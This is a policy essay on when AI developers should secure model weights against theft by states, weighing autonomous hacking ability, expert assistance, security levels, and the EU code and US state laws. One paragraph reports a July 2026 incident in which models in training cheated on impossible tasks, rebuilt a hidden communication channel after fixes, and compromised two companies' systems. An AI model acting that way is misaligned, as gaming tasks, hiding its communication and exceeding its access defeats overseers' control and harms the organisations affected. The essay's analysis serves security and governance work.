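Open models also provide some expert assistance. In one test Kumari describes, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack on the Chrome browser. The work took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and it cost $20.40. The flaws were already public, so the test doesn't show that the model could supply experts with zero-days as well as the best closed models can.

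States may already be using agents of their own. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. It is unclear which model the attackers used. Booz Allen also sells cyber services, so it benefits if the threat looks serious.

The main capability a state could still gain by theft is autonomous hacking of better-defended targets. GPT-6 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No open model appears to have a published result on that network. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. A state that had stolen Astra at its release in September 2026 would have shared that ability only with the developers and their customers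 until then.

A lead of a few months can be enough, because a state that has broken into a network may keep its access for years, long after open models have caught up with the stolen one. A state with lasting access to a developer's systems could also take each new model as it appeared and keep its lead.

Under its rules, Google may adjust the security it recommends for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection. This is reasonable for old models, but Google would have to compare them with the public models on long attacks against defended networks, where the gap in capability seems to be widest, as well as on short tasks.

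### Whether a state could run enough copies

A state that steals a model's weights also needs computers to run them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 tokens a second. One copy could make about 190 attempts in four months of continuous running, and a hundred copies could make about 19,000. At AISI's median cost of $168 per attempt, 19,000 attempts would cost about $3.2 million, less than a third of the budget RAND assumes for one standard state operation.

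That price assumes somebody else owns the machines. A state running stolen weights would need enough advanced chips, and the United States restricts their export to China. The restrictions may not be fully effective, since Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips. A state could rent computing abroad, but it would have to put terabytes of stolen weights on the machines of a company that might notice. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many copies of a leading model any state could run.

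A shortage of chips reduces the value of autonomous hacking more than the value of expert assistance. A hundred hackers consulting a model need only a limited number of copies, but a state using the model to do more hacking than its staff could would want to run as many copies as possible. A state with good hackers but few chips might therefore gain more from using a stolen model as an assistant than as an independent attacker.

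### Copies that reach weaker groups

Theft by a state may also give criminals and amateurs access to a model they could not steal themselves. The state might share it with contractors or friendly gangs, an employee might sell it, or another country might steal it in turn. The leaked copy would then be as hard to control as an open model.

Hacking tools have spread this way before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that most specialists attribute to the US National Security Agency. About a month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world.

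A leak adds much less harm once open models are equally capable. Suppose a state that holds a stolen model has a 20 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. If the model stays ahead of open models for six months, the chance of a leak in that time is about 11 per cent. With three such states acting independently, it rises to about 28 per cent. The real chance is unknown, but a state has good reasons to prevent a leak, which would end its advantage over rivals and might expose the theft.

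If a state steals a model's weights and they then leak to others, Google's argument about who can steal is weaker, including in biology, because the people who gain most no longer have to get past the developer's defences. Such leaks matter most for models that help beginners or hack on their own. A leaked expert assistant is less dangerous when the people who obtain it cannot direct it. An amateur who could not pay for the hardware could not run even an autonomous model, but a criminal group could run it and sell access.

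### Breaking into the next laboratory

A state could also use a stolen model to attack another AI developer. The Zero Energy network is a rough stand-in for such a target because it represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for ordinary business, administration and research. The Astra models had to gain administrative control of the research zone. But the network had no security staff, real users or cloud services. An attacker who gained control of a developer's research network would also still have to copy terabytes of weights without being stopped.

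The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is the closest real example. According to a timeline relayed by CSIS, models in training that had accidentally been given impossible tasks used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it while compromising both companies' systems. The incident shows that agents can defeat some of an AI developer's controls, but these agents started inside OpenAI, whereas an outside thief would first have to gain access. There is no evidence that the agents took any weights.

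Google assigns security to each capability separately, with SL2+ for help with cyber attacks and SL4 for fully automated AI research. But a state that stole a cyber-capable model protected at SL2+ could use it to attack the laboratory holding the research model, which complicates this approach. The laboratory would have some protection if its own models were better, because it could use them to find its weaknesses first, but it would have less if the thief had taken the best model available.

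Skilled people still matter most in operations like hacking a single well-guarded laboratory, where one alarm may end the attempt. For that purpose, a model that finds zero-days and helps a state's best hackers avoid detection could be more useful than one that runs thousands of conspicuous attacks by itself.

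## When should protection against state thieves be required?

Protection against state hackers takes years to build, while a model's hacking ability can go from worrying to dangerous in months. A rule that applies only once a model can break into well-defended systems alone would therefore come too late for the first such model. A trigger based on how much a model helps experts would give more warning, but nobody has measured that help well enough to say when a model has reached the threshold. Laws and official codes leave the choice of security level to developers, and none of them expressly requires protection against state hackers for either ability. Developers may therefore have to start building this protection before anyone settles which ability should trigger the requirement.

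### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. As a precaution, it treated the model as High in cyber, the first of its models to be treated that way. It placed Astra at Critical 208 days later, on 1 September. In practice OpenAI had less warning, because by 7 August, 183 days after the GPT-5.3-Codex release, it could no longer rule out Critical ability.

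This is one interval at one company, and it depended on OpenAI's tests and caution as well as on the models. If GPT-5.3-Codex had not quite reached High in February, the true interval was shorter.

In 2024, RAND gave no date for the higher security levels but warned that some of the work might take years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes a two-to-three-year programme, led by the White House, to develop the tools for SL5. Without it, Nevo thinks the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, warns that SL5 could take five years of research and development. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Their group, the SL5 Task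 Force, draws on about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data centre companies.

All of these people want the work to begin soon, and none of them has built such a facility. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long SL4 alone would take. It should take less time than SL5 because it does not require a completely isolated network, but it still depends on specialised hardware and may require changes to data centres.

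Developers are also starting from a low level of security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claims that no company met even SL3 in July 2025. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated higher levels, with most leading developers finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and a few possibly starting on SL4. Companies do not publish their levels, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

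#### Why it takes so long

Developers have to prepare for state thieves early, partly because the protection depends on new chip features. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, so that a thief who controls the rest of the computer still cannot read them. Current commercial chips don't fully allow this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attacks. These features take years to develop, so a developer has to persuade chip makers to include them long before it needs them.

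Buildings and staff also take a long time to prepare. The draft standard borrows from American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against the faint signals that computers emit. It calls for deep background checks, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

If SL5 takes two to three years to build, OpenAI would have had to start between September 2023 and September 2024 to have it ready when the company placed Astra at Critical. If OpenAI had started on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have finished between February 2028 and February 2029, 17 to 29 months too late.

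Hacking ability is also growing so quickly that developers may need to start building protection against state thieves well before models seem to require it. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could finish alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows about 34-fold in two years and 200-fold in three. If SL5 takes two to three years to build, a developer who wanted it in place by the time models could finish 20-hour tasks would have to start when they could finish only tasks of 6 to 35 minutes. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, and few people would call that level of ability a reason for state-level protection.

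#### Preparing early and deciding later

Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose that developers do the slow work in advance, so that they could switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. On the same trend, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in six months. A developer that wanted SL5 in place before models could complete 20-hour tasks could therefore wait to decide until they could complete tasks of about eight hours. At the faster rates that AISI reported in July for the same token budget, it would have to decide at three to five hours.

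OpenAI warned about Astra almost exactly six months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. If the slow work had been complete and OpenAI had decided to activate SL5 on 5 February, the protection would have been ready about two days before the warning. If OpenAI had decided in March, the protection would not have been ready by then.

Some of this preparation has started. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers. Nevo suggests small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them. A developer could move a model into one if it turned out to be dangerous after training. This would help protect against later thefts, but a state might already have taken a checkpoint from the less secure place where the developer trained the model.

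### What laws and codes require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the machines that hold them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code calls for adequate protection throughout a model's life against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

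Under the code, each developer sets its own security goal and names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, plus any others the developer expects given its models' abilities. It therefore has to cover states only if the developer expects them to attack. OpenAI could hardly claim that no state would want Astra, but the code doesn't specify which RAND level would be adequate.

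The code's description of cyber risk covers both helping people carry out attacks and automating them, but it does not set a separate level of security for either. Its signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and METR (2025) includes this commitment in a template for developers. The commitment could raise the expected standard over time, but only after someone has shown that better protection works.

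California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against tampering and theft, but it sets no minimum level of security. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition also includes expert-level help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention help to human hackers. A model that made a state's hackers ten times as productive could therefore fall outside the cyber part of the definition, though its developer would still have to describe how it secures the weights.

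The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach. It relies on developers' published frameworks and on reports of serious incidents, and it doesn't set a security level either.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to protect Astra against theft by nation-states by a particular date. The state laws mainly turn a company's published promises into legal duties, which may encourage companies to promise less. OpenAI has published no specific security standard for Critical models, so a Californian court would have little to enforce.

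### What strict security costs

The best recent evidence about the expense and delay of protection comes from OpenAI's changes of August 2026, although most of them were meant to contain the models rather than to keep thieves out. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference (the running of models) it covers, so a fixed computing budget leaves about five-sixths for the inference. The two-week pause in some training used up 7 to 12 per cent of a lead of four to seven months over open models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, so there is little to compare it with.

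RAND expects SL4, a level of protection against state thieves, to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. RAND thinks developers can reduce the problem with restricted software that lets researchers run experiments on a model but not copy it.

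SL5 would change how developers train models. Under the draft standard, the weights would stay in sealed zones, each inside a single building, and a physical limit would cap how fast data could leave each zone. Two terabytes of weights would cross a connection of one gigabit a second in under five hours, but a limit of one megabyte a second would stretch this to 23 days, giving the developer time to notice a theft. The limit would also obstruct training one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the data between sites once a day on encrypted drives, but they call this idea speculative and accept that training across sites may prove infeasible.

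Their design also has no connection to the outside world. They assume that by the time a developer needs SL5, its models will be worth more for its own research than for sale. The design does not suit a model like Astra, whose benefits depend partly on outside defenders using it. RAND thought in 2024 that serving customers at SL5 would need further research, but its SL4 measures allow developers to serve them.

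SL4 is therefore the more plausible requirement for a model that is dangerous only because of its hacking ability. Nevo's view of SL5 supports this. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, he said that even a national project to build advanced AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. SL4 would still leave some risk of theft, since a state might assign its best people to stealing a model that no rival could match.

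Nevo expects full-scale data centres secured to SL5 to cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the government own them.

A rough calculation shows when strict security might be worth the delay it causes. If it slowed research by 10 per cent, a developer would lose 1.2 months of progress in a year, which is 17 to 30 per cent of a lead of four to seven months. A theft erases the developer's whole lead over the state that commits it. If only the lead mattered, strict security would therefore be worthwhile when it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 17 to 30 percentage points. Counting the harm from attacks the thief could carry out with the weights would lower that threshold. But slower research loses the developer ground to every rival, whereas a theft helps only one.

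A company that pays these costs when its competitors don't may fall behind. Nevo argues that developers bear only part of the harm from a theft, so competition leads them to spend too little on security. A legal requirement could solve this problem within one country, but it would not bind developers elsewhere.

### No state-level protection for hacking ability

Google takes this position, setting SL2+ for cyber and SL4 only for fully automated AI research. In its favour, open models catch up with closed ones within months, and weak targets face automated attacks whether or not anyone steals a closed model. The rule also leaves researchers free to work quickly, including on tools for defenders. Finally, the necessary security would take years to build, and requiring it sooner would either stop development or go unenforced.

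Much of the case against Google's rule is that defenders may not know a theft has happened, and that a state could use the stolen model against other AI laboratories. Another objection is that developers may need SL4 soon anyway, whatever they decide about hacking. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If that is right, developers that follow Google's advice on AI research need to start building SL4 now. Requiring SL4 for hacking ability too would then mean spending the money a year or two earlier, which is much cheaper than building SL4 for hacking alone. This argument is weaker if automated research arrives later than OpenAI expects.

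Google's alert thresholds, which are test results that indicate a model may soon reach a dangerous ability, could help with preparation. Google can lower them if progress speeds up. But reaching a threshold leads to a response plan, and the recommended security level for cyber is still no higher than SL2+.

### A trigger at autonomous intrusion

A rule could require SL4 once a model given only a goal can complete an intrusion against a hardened target. Nobody has adopted this rule. Meta's cyber threshold and one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical come close, but neither company commits to stopping states from stealing its weights.

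A rule based on autonomous hacking would target the ability that a state would gain most from stealing and would find hardest to get from an account or an open model. It would exempt most models, so developers would bear the heavy costs of protection only for the most dangerous ones. Autonomous hacking is also easier to test than expert assistance, because testers can let the model work on its own and see whether it succeeds.

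The drawback of this rule is that protection may come too late, because a model has to exist before it can meet the test, and a state may already be trying to steal it by then. The rule also doesn't cover a model that can find zero-days for a state's best hackers but can't run a hacking campaign on its own.

Developers could also avoid the trigger by never running a hard enough test. No one has published a complete test against a network with active defenders, so a developer could always say that its model had not been shown to reach the threshold. A better version would require SL4 unless the developer could rule the ability out, though this would sometimes impose SL4 on models that don't need it. OpenAI used that standard for Astra on 7 August.

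### An earlier trigger at strong expert assistance

Under this rule, a developer would need SL4 once its model greatly increased what skilled hackers could do. No developer has adopted this rule, though Microsoft comes closest because its Critical level accounts for highly skilled attackers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* supports the broader idea that legal duties to protect weights should grow stricter as models become more capable, but it does not distinguish between kinds of hacking ability.

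A trigger based on expert assistance suits the threat from leading states, which can steal weights and also employ the experts who would benefit from the model's help. It would cover models that can find zero-day vulnerabilities but cannot hack autonomously, which a trigger based on autonomy misses. Most importantly, it would apply earlier, which is valuable when the required security takes years to build.

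One argument against requiring protection because a model helps expert hackers is that the evidence is weak. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of experts using recent models, and contest results are a poor basis for a rule that costs billions. States can also get much of this help without stealing anything. And because programmers value the same skills that help hackers, almost every leading model might soon qualify, which would make the rule a permanent duty on every leading developer. Some people would welcome that, but it would be simpler to impose the duty directly than to tie it to a test that every model passes.

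### A trigger on measured quantities

A rule could also be based on how many operator-hours a successful intrusion takes and how often intrusions succeed against a defended network, regardless of the labels. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that developers can tell when they are getting close, and they find that most industry thresholds lack this precision. They would combine tests and real-world evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that can be updated as new evidence arrives. But their worked example is about phishing, and they propose no limit on operator-hours. Nobody appears to support this full rule.

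If each attempt takes h operator-hours and succeeds with probability p, a success takes h/p operator-hours on average. An unaided hacker who always succeeds might need 100 hours, and an assisted hacker might need 60. An agent that needs two hours of supervision per attempt and succeeds 60 per cent of the time would take 3.3 operator-hours per success. This measure puts assistance and autonomy on the same scale, so nobody has to decide how much supervision an agent can have and still count as autonomous.

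The rule also needs the success rate, p, because a completely unattended model uses no operator-hours even if it almost never succeeds. A legislator might require SL4 when a model cuts the operator-hours per success to a tenth and succeeds at least half the time against a network with security staff. In this example, the supervised agent would meet both conditions if it kept its 60 per cent success rate against those staff. The assisted hacker would not meet the condition on hours.

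A rule based on a model's success rate would need tests with many attempts. Suppose the limit is success in half of all attempts, and testers run only ten. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would reach the limit more than a third of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would miss it about one time in six. With 100 attempts, each mistake would happen less than 3 per cent of the time.

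A hundred attempts would be affordable. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time per attempt on the Zero Energy range, they would require about $17,000 of computing and 1,540 hours in total. Paying four defenders $100 an hour each to watch every attempt would add about $616,000. Measuring operator-hours would cost more, because testers would have to pay skilled hackers to attack the network with and without the model.

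Interpreting the results is harder. A model's success rate depends on how good the defenders are, and staff who know about the test will probably be more alert than usual. Setting the limits would also be a political choice. A state might value a model that succeeds one time in five if failures had few consequences, while a cautious spy might have no use for it.

### The rules applied to three models

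The table applies each rule to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, assuming that state-level protection means SL4.

| Rule | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state-level protection for hacking ability | SL2+ at most | SL2+ | SL2+ |
| Autonomous intrusion against hardened targets | No duty | No duty if the ability needs proof. Unclear if the developer must rule it out | SL4 from 7 August if the developer must rule it out. No duty yet if the ability needs proof |
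| Strong expert assistance | SL4 from 5 February, but only as a precaution | SL4 from April | SL4 already due during development |
| Measured quantities | Nobody has the data | Nobody has the data | Nobody has the data |

The expert-assistance rule is hardest to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High without publishing a comparison of hackers working with and without it, so the rule would have applied in February only if precaution were enough to trigger it. The case for applying the rule to Mythos Preview is somewhat stronger because disclosed flaws rose under Project Glasswing.

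For the autonomy trigger, AISI's results don't show whether Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended network. Astra comes closer to meeting the trigger, but nobody has published a test of it against security staff. Although Astra is good at breaking in, its weak results on evasion suggest that it might fail against alert defenders.

None of the four rules would have protected these models in time if security work had begun only when the rule applied. A law could stop development until the security was ready, which might take two to three years for SL5. Developers abroad would continue, and open models would overtake the halted model long before the work was done. A law could instead let development continue and set a deadline, but the model that triggered the rule would remain exposed until then.

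The results change if the slow work is already complete and activation takes six months. An expert-assistance rule that applied to GPT-5.3-Codex would have put OpenAI's protection in place in early August, about a month before it released Astra. The same rule applied to Mythos Preview would have protected Anthropic's models from October. An autonomy rule that applied on 7 August would have protected Astra only from about 7 February 2027, five months after its release, and an open model may have matched it by then. The earlier trigger therefore has better timing, but only for a developer that acts on weak evidence and has already done the slow work.

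### When a requirement should lapse

A state has little reason to steal a model that is no better than a public one. The EU's code reflects this by exempting a model from its security commitment if at least one downloadable model is more capable. Otherwise, the developer must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them.

AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months. If that is right, a requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex would have lapsed between June and September 2026, and one for Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. A requirement for Astra would lapse between January and April 2027. Each model would therefore be subject to the requirement for only a short time.

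The burden on a leading developer would last much longer, because the requirement would apply again to each new model. OpenAI already had GPT-6.2 Astra by December 2026. A developer would keep using the buildings, chips and vetted staff as long as it remained ahead, so letting the requirement lapse for older models would mainly allow it to move them to cheaper and more convenient systems.

A rule that lets protection lapse also needs a test of whether an open model matches the closed one. GLM-5.3 wrote about as many working exploits as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which would have supported lifting protection from Mythos Preview in August. But open models have tended to lag further on long attacks across whole networks. A sensible rule would therefore require an open model to match the closed one on the ability that triggered the protection, in tests run by someone other than the developer.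 The EU code compares models' general capabilities, so a model could lose its protection because an open model had overtaken it at everything except hacking.

It is better to keep protection in place for a short time after an open model appears to catch up, because lifting it too early could do irreversible harm, while lifting it a few months late would be a minor inconvenience to the developer on a model it is probably about to replace. The delay would also give testers time to check whether the open model matches the protected one on longer attacks.
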